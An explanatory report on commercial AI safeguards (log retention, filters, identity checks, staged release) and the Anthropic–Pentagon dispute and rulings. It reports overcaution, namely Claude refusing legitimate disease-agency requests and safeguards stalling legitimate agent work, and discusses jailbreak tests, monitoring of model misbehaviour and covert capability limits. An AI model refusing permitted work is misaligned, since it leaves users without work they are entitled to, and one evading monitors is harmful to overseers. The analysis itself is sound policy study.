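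Both companies also exclude features that need storage, such as uploaded files, batch jobs and hosted agents. Anthropic's customers can use these features, but each feature's own retention rules then apply to their data.

In 2026, Anthropic tightened its data retention rules for some models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, all of which require at least 30 days of retention by default. Customers can still use Anthropic's other models on their old terms, or turn on retention for one workspace without changing the rest of the company's settings. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock blocks a request if the customer's settings don't allow the retention the model requires. The software therefore enforces a condition that a salesperson might otherwise waive.

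OpenAI's rules depend more on the customer. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and offers zero retention to customers it approves. It can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its filters flag and have people read it. This lets most approved customers keep zero retention, but OpenAI has to suspect a customer before withdrawing it, and without the logs it lacks one source of evidence that could raise suspicion.

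Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* reports that Google sets specific conditions for zero retention with its Gemini models. Mistral, a French developer, exempts zero-retention API traffic from abuse monitoring as well as log storage, according to terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

Anthropic's temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with its claim that logs are essential. The company limited the exemption to Fable and mainly to customers' internal business applications, and kept its real-time filters running. Those limits make a malicious customer less likely, but they do little about criminals who steal a respectable customer's credentials, and Anthropic gives such theft as one of its reasons for keeping logs. Anthropic gave no estimate of the added risk in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether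 it judged these customers safe enough without logs or accepted more risk to keep their business.

### Customers' own machines and isolated networks

Some customers want the model on their premises. Google has offered Gemini for customers' own data centres since 2025, including for networks with no internet connection. Others choose a model they can run without its developer, which avoids the question of whether to accept the developer's safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking to open models and "sovereign AI", meaning systems under their own or their country's control.

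If the customer's machines stay connected, the developer can still send filter updates and receive whatever reports the customer agrees to share. The developer depends on the customer to install the updates and leave the filter on. It also has to protect the model's weights in a building it doesn't control.

On an isolated network, the developer loses nearly all contact with the system after installation. It can supply monitoring software, but the alerts stay inside the network, and someone has to carry each update in by hand. If that happens once a quarter, a jailbreak published the day after an update could work for about three months. In the simulation described earlier, Clymer and colleagues judged a one-month repair deadline short enough for their hypothetical assistant, and quarterly updates would miss it. A licence that expires every 30 days would let the developer cut off a customer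 eventually, though not during an attack. A hospital or power company may not accept a system that stops working when a renewal doesn't arrive.

### Identity checks

Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some business customers for a government identity document before they can use certain models. Individuals may not want to send a passport scan to another company, and some don't have an acceptable document. A firm that builds the model into its own product worries that checking its users could mean giving the model's developer a list of its clients.

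Without identity checks, the developer can still read logs and update filters, but it can't easily tell when several accounts belong to one person, and someone it suspends can return under another name. It also loses information that makes other safeguards more precise. OpenAI, for example, makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A developer that knows nothing about its users has to choose one setting for all of them.

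If a business won't identify its users, the developer can vet the business and make it responsible for them. This works better for a bank's employees than for the public users of a small company's chatbot. If one of those public users misuses the model, the developer may have to choose between tolerating the misuse and cutting off the whole company.

The functions each arrangement leaves the developer are roughly as follows.

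| Arrangement | Patterns across conversations | Investigating incidents | Updating filters | Suspending an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Lost | Flagged content only | Possible, with fewer real examples | Kept |
| Customer's own machines, connected | Only if the customer reports them | Customer must cooperate | Customer must install updates | Through the licence |
| Isolated network | Local software only | Customer must cooperate | Slow, by hand | When the licence expires |
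| No identity checks | Weaker across accounts | User may stay unknown | Kept | Easy to evade |

### What safeguards cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", where inference is the computing a model does to produce its outputs. If the monitored work made up 30% of a company's computing, the overhead would be 6% of the total. Constantin describes the overhead as "a fifth of the machine", which is easy to misread as a fifth of all the company's computing.

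In August that work was reinforcement-learning training and tests in which OpenAI's stronger models used tools, plus all tool use by Astra, then unreleased. The monitors looked for misbehaviour by the models themselves, such as unauthorised access or data theft, so the figure isn't an estimate of what it would cost to search customers' logs for misuse. OpenAI also warned that the cost varied substantially between workloads. When Astra came out in September, the company extended similar monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as having a "significant compute cost" but gives no number.

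Filters on customers' traffic have better published measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of filters that Anthropic trained to block help with dangerous weapons. In an automated test, the filters reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later design had a refusal rate of 0.05% and used a fortieth of the compute of a simpler filter.

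Extra refusals that average 0.38% of requests can still be a serious problem for some customers. If they all fell on the 2% of traffic that concerned chemistry and biology, 19% of those requests would fail. A law firm would hardly notice, but a toxicology laboratory might cancel its contract. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks, but did not publish how often this happens. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, while the same task stops if it runs through the API. The safeguards therefore disrupt businesses with unattended agents more.

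Safeguards also cause delay. Besides its two-week training pause, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic opened a public beta of customer-held logs 83 days after announcing them and 167 days after the original policy took effect. The financial cost is small. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and Metz reports that Anthropic expects customers' extra storage fees to be "immaterial" next to their other cloud costs.

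### What the substitutes restore

Automated review replaces the developer's staff with software. In Anthropic's system of customer-held logs, the stored records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). When a scan finds something suspicious, the software creates an alert file, which Anthropic calls a "Safety Case" (unrelated to the structured arguments of the same name). Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (2026) that the file gives the type of harm and the numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back.

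This restores most of the ability to find patterns within one customer's traffic. As of September, Anthropic hadn't said how long a period the software examines at once, and a patient attacker could exploit a short one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the cloud provider runs the checks on Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, and that Anthropic doesn't use the data to train filters. The substitute therefore does little to keep filters up to date. An attacker who works through several customers at once is also harder to catch, because nobody can compare those customers' transcripts.

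OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives the company the category and severity of each alert but none of the content. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it can use that information to decide whether to act against an account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal.

Human review is still useful for sorting real attacks from false alarms. Suppose a customer has a million conversations a month and ten of them are part of an attack. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 will produce about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. If the developer sees only each alert's category and severity, it must either act on the alerts even though 92% of them are false or wait for the customer to investigate. Waiting is safer with a bank than with a customer the developer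 knows little about.

An independent auditor could do that work if the customer and the developer don't trust each other. The auditor's staff would need clearance to read the flagged conversations. They could then confirm an attack and describe the method to the developer without revealing the customer's data. This would make investigation possible again and give the developer some of the material it needs to update its filters. At an isolated site, they could check that the filter is running and up to date. But an auditor who visits twice a year can't stop an attack in progress, and neither Anthropic's scheme nor OpenAI's gives an outside auditor this role.

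In November OpenAI began testing a stricter form of privacy, in which prompts stay encrypted even while the model processes them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, explains that the processing runs on isolated hardware whose security others can verify. A filter can still work if it runs inside the same isolated environment. The technique might also help with customer-run installations, since the developer could use the hardware to verify that nobody had removed the filter.

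### When a safeguard is commercially unavailable

A developer can still use a safeguard that lowers its profit. Suppose a company would pay $100,000 a year for a model that costs $40,000 to run, and monitoring adds 20% to the running cost. The developer's profit falls from $60,000 to $52,000. If the company dislikes the monitoring and will now pay only $70,000, the profit falls to $22,000. Monitoring rules out the sale only if the company won't pay the $48,000 it costs to run the model with monitoring. A bank whose rules forbid outside logs won't pay anything for a product that includes them, so the developer can't make the sale by lowering the price.

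Developers have an obvious reason to describe the second situation as the third. Before a developer calls a safeguard unavailable, it should be able to show:

- which customers refuse the safeguard, and which law, contract or internal rule prevents them from accepting it;
- that they turned down a real offer at a price that only just covered the developer's costs;
- that they also refused other versions that would have kept the risk within tolerance, such as shorter retention or review by their own staff;
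- that someone with no stake in the sale has checked this evidence, and when they will check it again.

Anthropic's case meets part of this test. More than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, helped design the new system and gave specific reasons for refusing the old one. Help Net Security points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers, so their objections don't show what the whole market would accept. Anthropic also continued to offer Fable with the logs to all commercial customers. Anthropic may have been unable to hold logs for the banks, but logging was still possible because the banks agreed to hold the logs themselves.

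Whether customers refuse a safeguard also depends on what else they can buy. A company that merely dislikes logging can refuse it as long as OpenAI sells a comparable model without it, but might accept it if every developer required logs. A bank bound by confidentiality rules would still refuse. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of customer it has before concluding that competition makes a safeguard impossible.

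## What happened when the Pentagon rejected a developer's restrictions?

In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, the US Department of Defense declared the company a risk to national security and barred contractors from using those models in defence work. A bank that refused a developer's safeguards would just buy another model. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the cases were decided under different statutes. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

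### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar agreements that summer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from facts neither side disputed.

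The department was using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its terms were looser than the public ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each strike. These restrictions caused no trouble for a long time. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with them in place, after 18 months of vetting.

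In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services, so Anthropic was then asking for an exception to a department-wide rule.

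Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that the government can't do without it.

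Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors that they could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations and written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one.

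The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. It also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies cut off access. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two formal designations. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, so the military could keep removing Claude.

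### Why Anthropic kept two restrictions

Anthropic would not license Claude for autonomous weapons because its training and testing had not convinced it that Claude was reliable enough. It argued that language models make mistakes their developers can't fully predict, and that when a weapon chooses its own targets, nobody can catch a mistake before it kills someone.

A hypothetical example shows why human review matters. Suppose a system examines 10,000 civilian vehicles and 100 military ones, and classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would mark 99 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones as targets. Without review, about half of its strikes would hit civilians despite its high accuracy. If a person reviewed every target and caught nine out of ten of the false ones, the strikes would still hit 10 civilian vehicles.

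Better evidence could overturn this safety judgement. Amodei said in his February statement that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them reliable. The weak point in Anthropic's argument is the lack of public figures. Judge Lin's order contains no error rate for Claude in this role, and soldiers also misidentify targets, so outsiders can't tell how far short of an acceptable standard the model fell.

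The argument about surveillance depends much less on mistakes. American law restricts how the government collects information about its citizens, but agencies can buy much of it, including records of people's movements and web browsing, from data brokers without a warrant. This was tolerable partly because combining the records took so much work. A capable model could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone, at a scale legislators hadn't considered. Anthropic concluded that some surveillance could be legal and still violate the privacy the law was meant to protect.

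Anthropic also had a reliability concern about surveillance: Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Fixing that would not have settled the matter, because a perfectly accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, and so more objectionable to anyone who shares Anthropic's view of privacy. Progress in AI therefore tends to strengthen the case for the surveillance restriction, even as it weakens the case for the weapons restriction. The surveillance restriction rests mainly on a judgement about rights, which testing the model cannot confirm or refute.

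Both restrictions were weak safeguards. They were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. Isolated networks impose similar limits on any developer. If the department had signed the contract and then broken it, Anthropic might never have found out. The restrictions could work only if the department complied, perhaps helped by its own lawyers and inspectors.

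### Why the department refused them

The department argued that the military must obey the law, and that Congress, the courts and an elected president have a mandate to decide what the law allows, while a supplier does not. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and he publicly accused the company of trying to seize a veto.

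The department also had a practical argument, since a commander who builds a plan around a tool needs to know that it will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. Even so, having to call a supplier during a battle is a poor arrangement, and a department with dozens of suppliers would struggle to track a different list of prohibited uses for each.

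Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, defends the department on these grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

These arguments are reasonably strong on who should decide, but they don't address whether Claude was reliable enough to fire weapons on its own. A lawful use can still be unsafe, and the gap between lawful and safe may be wide here, because the department's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban fully autonomous systems. The department can also revise that directive without asking Congress. In terms of the deployment rule, the department told Anthropic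 which restrictions it would permit but didn't offer evidence that the risk without the restrictions it rejected was acceptable.

The arguments also support only a change of supplier. Anthropic accepted that outcome and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company's model. To justify excluding Anthropic from the supply chain as well, the department needed the further premise that a company with such strong views might secretly build them into its product. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

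That was technically wrong. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department's systems, the company can't access, alter or shut down the model, and the department tests each new model before using it. The department later changed its argument. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports that the department's "true concern" was now that Anthropic might hide limits in a future model before delivery, and that testing might miss them. This concern is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. But the same is true of every developer's models, and the department conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

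### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

The California case concerned the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law from 2010. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage them, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" them. Judge Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts. Anthropic had argued openly about its contract, and she saw no basis for inferring from its stubbornness in negotiations that it would commit sabotage.

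The department had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which ones he had considered. His letters said that none was available but didn't discuss any. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. He did so while still negotiating the contract, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

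On the First Amendment, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The memorandum described Anthropic as "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth attacked its "rhetoric" in his announcement. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without criticising it publicly. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the private negotiations had stayed cordial and the government threatened a designation only after the dispute became public. The department's later conduct didn't help its case either. The White House was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

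She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The court issued a permanent injunction against the punishment, but the order doesn't give any developer a right to sell to the military on its own terms. The department can still choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

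### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The second designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Challenges to designations under that section go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

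This statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The majority held that this training is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

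The majority relied on Claude's having sometimes refused tasks that government users requested, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Judge Lin had found similar evidence unpersuasive. The refusals she examined came from the ordinary commercial model, which declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation while talking to another supplier, but took no action, and Amodei later confirmed that the company didn't object.

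The two courts were partly using this evidence to answer different questions. The refusals at the disease agency are poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon, but better evidence that safety training can stop a legitimate user from doing legitimate work. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the latter was enough.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the rest of the decision. The majority accepted that the secretary could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic much, since the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. It held that letting Anthropic respond after the designation was sufficient because the department needed to act quickly. It rejected the free-speech claim because the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's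 advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

Judge Henderson would have interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by the words around it. The list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests hostile or deceptive manipulation, whereas in its broadest sense the word covers almost anything a supplier does to a product. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that honestly enforces a restriction officials dislike. Her view seems to fit the statute's purpose better, though the majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

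The ruling could affect safeguards well beyond the two in dispute. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms, but the majority's reasoning about manipulation rests on training. A model that refuses to help with chemical weapons is also designed to deny some users a function. The government would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work. But the statute's definition would no longer be much of an obstacle. National Law Review points out that the definition could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

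### Why both rulings can stand

The two decisions concern different government actions under different laws, so the military can comply with both. It is allowed to exclude Claude under the 2018 statute but not to revive the older designation or the wider boycott.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
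| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, subversion | Also data extraction and other manipulation |
| Why the government acted | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Required beforehand | Sufficient afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The statutory rulings are easy to reconcile, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because Hegseth made both designations at the same time, after the same negotiations. It is hard to see how one could be retaliation for speech and the other an ordinary response to a contract dispute. Judge Lin was also reviewing the president's and Hegseth's public attacks, which may explain some of the difference. Neither court binds the other, so the disagreement can last until a higher court resolves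 it.

National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the surviving order as fully in force despite Anthropic's win in California. The purchasing rule that applies the order forbids them to use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered contract. It is unclear whether that includes a payroll tool that runs on Claude, and some firms may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before all its judges if necessary. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats that concerned it. The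 court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February, hours after the department broke with Anthropic. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it had preserved red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

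The published weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is narrower than Anthropic's restriction. It forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently, but it applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that the contract ties the department to the rules as they stood at signing, which would prevent officials from loosening the limit by rewriting a directive. OpenAI also negotiated an amendment on surveillance within days, after heavy criticism. The amendment bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. That covers much of what Anthropic was worried about, though what counts as "intentionally" could be disputed.

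OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It would supply the model only through the cloud, so that nobody could install it on a drone. It would also keep control of its filters and keep employees with security clearances involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

He had a point about what a filter can detect. A filter can recognise a request to compile a file on a named American, but it usually can't determine whether an analyst has bought the underlying data or has a warrant for it, or whether an officer will review a list of targets before anyone fires. But Anthropic's contract terms gave it no way to see the department's prompts. If OpenAI's controls work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation, although its contract prohibits less. A developer that wanted real protection would ask for both stronger prohibitions and controls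 that can detect violations.

The department accepted these controls even though a filter that OpenAI runs could block a request in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. If the department had cared only about a model failing at a bad moment, OpenAI's safeguards should have worried it more. This suggests that the main issue was whether a supplier could prohibit something the law allows. The department, which said it had lost trust in Anthropic, might answer that it trusted OpenAI to run its filters in good faith.

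In April, Google signed an agreement for classified work that allows "any lawful government purpose". According to The Information, a technology news site, the agreement says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The wording on surveillance and weapons therefore looks more like a statement of intent than a restriction, and the requirement to adjust settings gives the government influence over the technical safeguards. According to Axios, xAI had accepted the department's standard of all lawful uses for classified systems in February, before the department designated Anthropic.

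### Rules that limit refusals

A government can also object to a model's behaviour without mentioning usage policies. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" became a point of dispute in an OpenAI contract. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A customer has good reason to want a low one, as the disease agency's experience with Claude shows, but a single rate doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from those that protect people.

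Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests and refuses 200, of which 180 are harmless and 20 are dangerous. If the contract allows only 100 refusals, the developer could comply by training the model to answer 100 more of the harmless requests, which would be an improvement for everyone. The developer could also train the model to refuse fewer requests of every kind, which would halve both groups of refusals and let 10 dangerous requests through. Because the refusal rate would be the same in both cases, a better contract would measure mistaken refusals separately and exclude the developer's agreed safeguards from the target.

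Hegseth's January memorandum is the broadest of the department's rules because it applies to every contract through which the department buys AI services. Civilian agencies may get a similar rule. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would license AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The clause would also bar the systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of a supplier's "discretionary policies". It would presumably still allow a refusal required by statute, but might not allow one based only on the developer's frontier safety policy, even if the developer considered it a required safeguard.

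Other federal rules concern models' outputs. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order affects training intended to correct bias, but it doesn't prevent a developer from refusing to help with weapons.

The proposed clause against discretionary refusals could also trigger the exception for federal contracts in California's SB 53. The developer would then be released from parts of its own published framework when it serves a federal agency.

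### What the refusal achieved and what it cost

Anthropic kept Claude from being licensed for the two uses it objected to, but it is unknown whether this prevented any surveillance or autonomous strikes. Judge Lin's order identifies no planned use of Claude for either purpose, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The department now has models from several companies on terms that allow more than Anthropic's did.

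An indirect effect is more plausible. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause days after Anthropic's refusal made the subject front-page news. The timing suggests that the refusal helped, although OpenAI was also under pressure from its own users and staff and might have asked for the change anyway. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, which is good evidence of sympathy within rival companies but much weaker evidence that those companies will insist on stricter terms.

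The costs are better documented, though the largest figures are forecasts. Anthropic lost its contracts with the department. A partner whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic predicted that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Judge Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures, so this prediction has not been fully tested.

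Anthropic may also have gained commercially from its refusal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the judges who refused to suspend the second designation in April pointed to some evidence that Anthropic had profited from its stand. The company's later rise in value is consistent with that, but so many other things affect the value of AI companies that the refusal's contribution can't be determined from the rise. A smaller developer with one large government customer might not have survived the same treatment.

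Trade associations told the court in California that their members now feared similar measures, and other developers may well have concluded that restrictions on lawful use are dangerous to ask for. The evidence for this is mixed. xAI accepted the department's terms before it saw what would happen to Anthropic, so fear of a designation can't explain its decision. Google signed afterwards, but it also had ordinary commercial reasons to want the contract.

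The break with Anthropic also hurt the department, which gave up a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". Its contractors had to rebuild products around other models. Judge Lin's order does not describe any comparison of how reliable Claude and its replacements would be in autonomous weapons. If Anthropic was right that current models make too many mistakes for this work, switching suppliers did not solve the problem.

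## Can a narrower release replace a blocked safeguard?

A developer that can't use a safeguard with all its customers may still be able to offer the model to some of them. In the running example, restricting the chemistry-capable model to vetted users brought the risk within tolerance without any logs. Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on restricted releases in 2026, after their models became good enough at hacking to be dangerous if misused. Vetting seems to replace filters fairly well, because a developer has less reason to block people it has checked, but it is a poor substitute for monitoring, because anyone who steals a vetted user's credentials gets the same access as that user.

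### From internal use to open weights

| Form of release | Safeguards still possible | Who must accept them | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All of them, including isolation and complete logs | The developer's staff | Yes, at once |
| Vetted partners | Contracts, security requirements, logs, limits on who may log in | Each partner, and sometimes a government | Yes, by ending a partner's access |
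| Identity-checked users | Logs, lasting bans, refusals adjusted to the user | Each user | Yes, one account at a time |
| General online access | Refusals, filters, and logs where customers accept them | Customers, through the terms of service | Yes, but everyone who relies on the model loses it |
| Open weights | Only what training has built into the model | Nobody | No |

A restricted release can allow a developer to use a safeguard that was blocked for commercial reasons, because customers who can't get a comparable model elsewhere are more likely to accept logging.

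A developer can also restrict what users receive. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model capable of hacking. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't instruct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. That is reasonable, although a list of flaws would also help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code.

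Restricting a model secretly is harder to defend, since customers can't accept or refuse a limit they don't know about. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic dropped covert limits on another model, Claude Fable 5, in June after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

### What each stage should test

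In a staged release, the developer moves from one of these forms to a wider one. A stage is a test only if its result could change the next step, so the developer has to decide in advance what it wants to learn and which finding would stop the wider release. A plan for a model like the one in the running example might look like this.

| Stage | Question | Evidence for widening access | Finding that stops or reverses it |
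|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Does the model stay within its permissions? | Monitors catch planted misbehaviour | The model does something unauthorised and the monitors miss it |
| Vetted partners | Do partners keep their access secure? | Audits and simulated thefts of credentials | Someone the developer never approved gets in |
| Identity-checked users | How many people attempt serious misuse? | Attempts stay well below the limit | Attempts exceed the limit, or banned users return |
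| General access | Can the safeguards withstand anyone? | Paid attackers fail for an agreed number of hours | A universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix by its deadline |
| Open weights | What can the model do with every protection removed? | Hostile retraining produces no dangerous ability | Any serious doubt, because the developer can't reverse this step |

Stages also have to be long enough. Suppose the developer wants to open the model to anyone who passes an identity check, still without logs. Its refusals and filter can cope with 400 serious attempts a year. It first admits a tenth of the intended users for three months. If the full release were going to attract 400 attempts a year, the developer should expect this many during the trial:

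400 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 10

If the full release were going to reach the limit, the developer would count 4 or fewer attempts in the trial only about 3% of the time. Counting 4 attempts is therefore fairly good evidence that the developer can continue, while a developer that counts 15 should stop. A two-week trial would provide very little evidence, because the developer would expect only 1.5 attempts and would see none about a fifth of the time even if the full release were going to reach the limit.

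This assumes that the first users resemble the later ones. The developer also counts only the misuse attempts that its refusals and filter recognise, so it would miss a user who spreads harmless-looking questions over a week. With logs, the developer would have caught that user, so the trial is least informative about the risk that the missing safeguard was meant to address.

Delaying wider access can be useful even without further testing if other people use the time to reduce the danger, for example by repairing software that the model could attack. The developer should then decide when to widen access based on how many repairs have been made.

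### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, partly as a test and partly to delay the release of the full model. In February 2019 it announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

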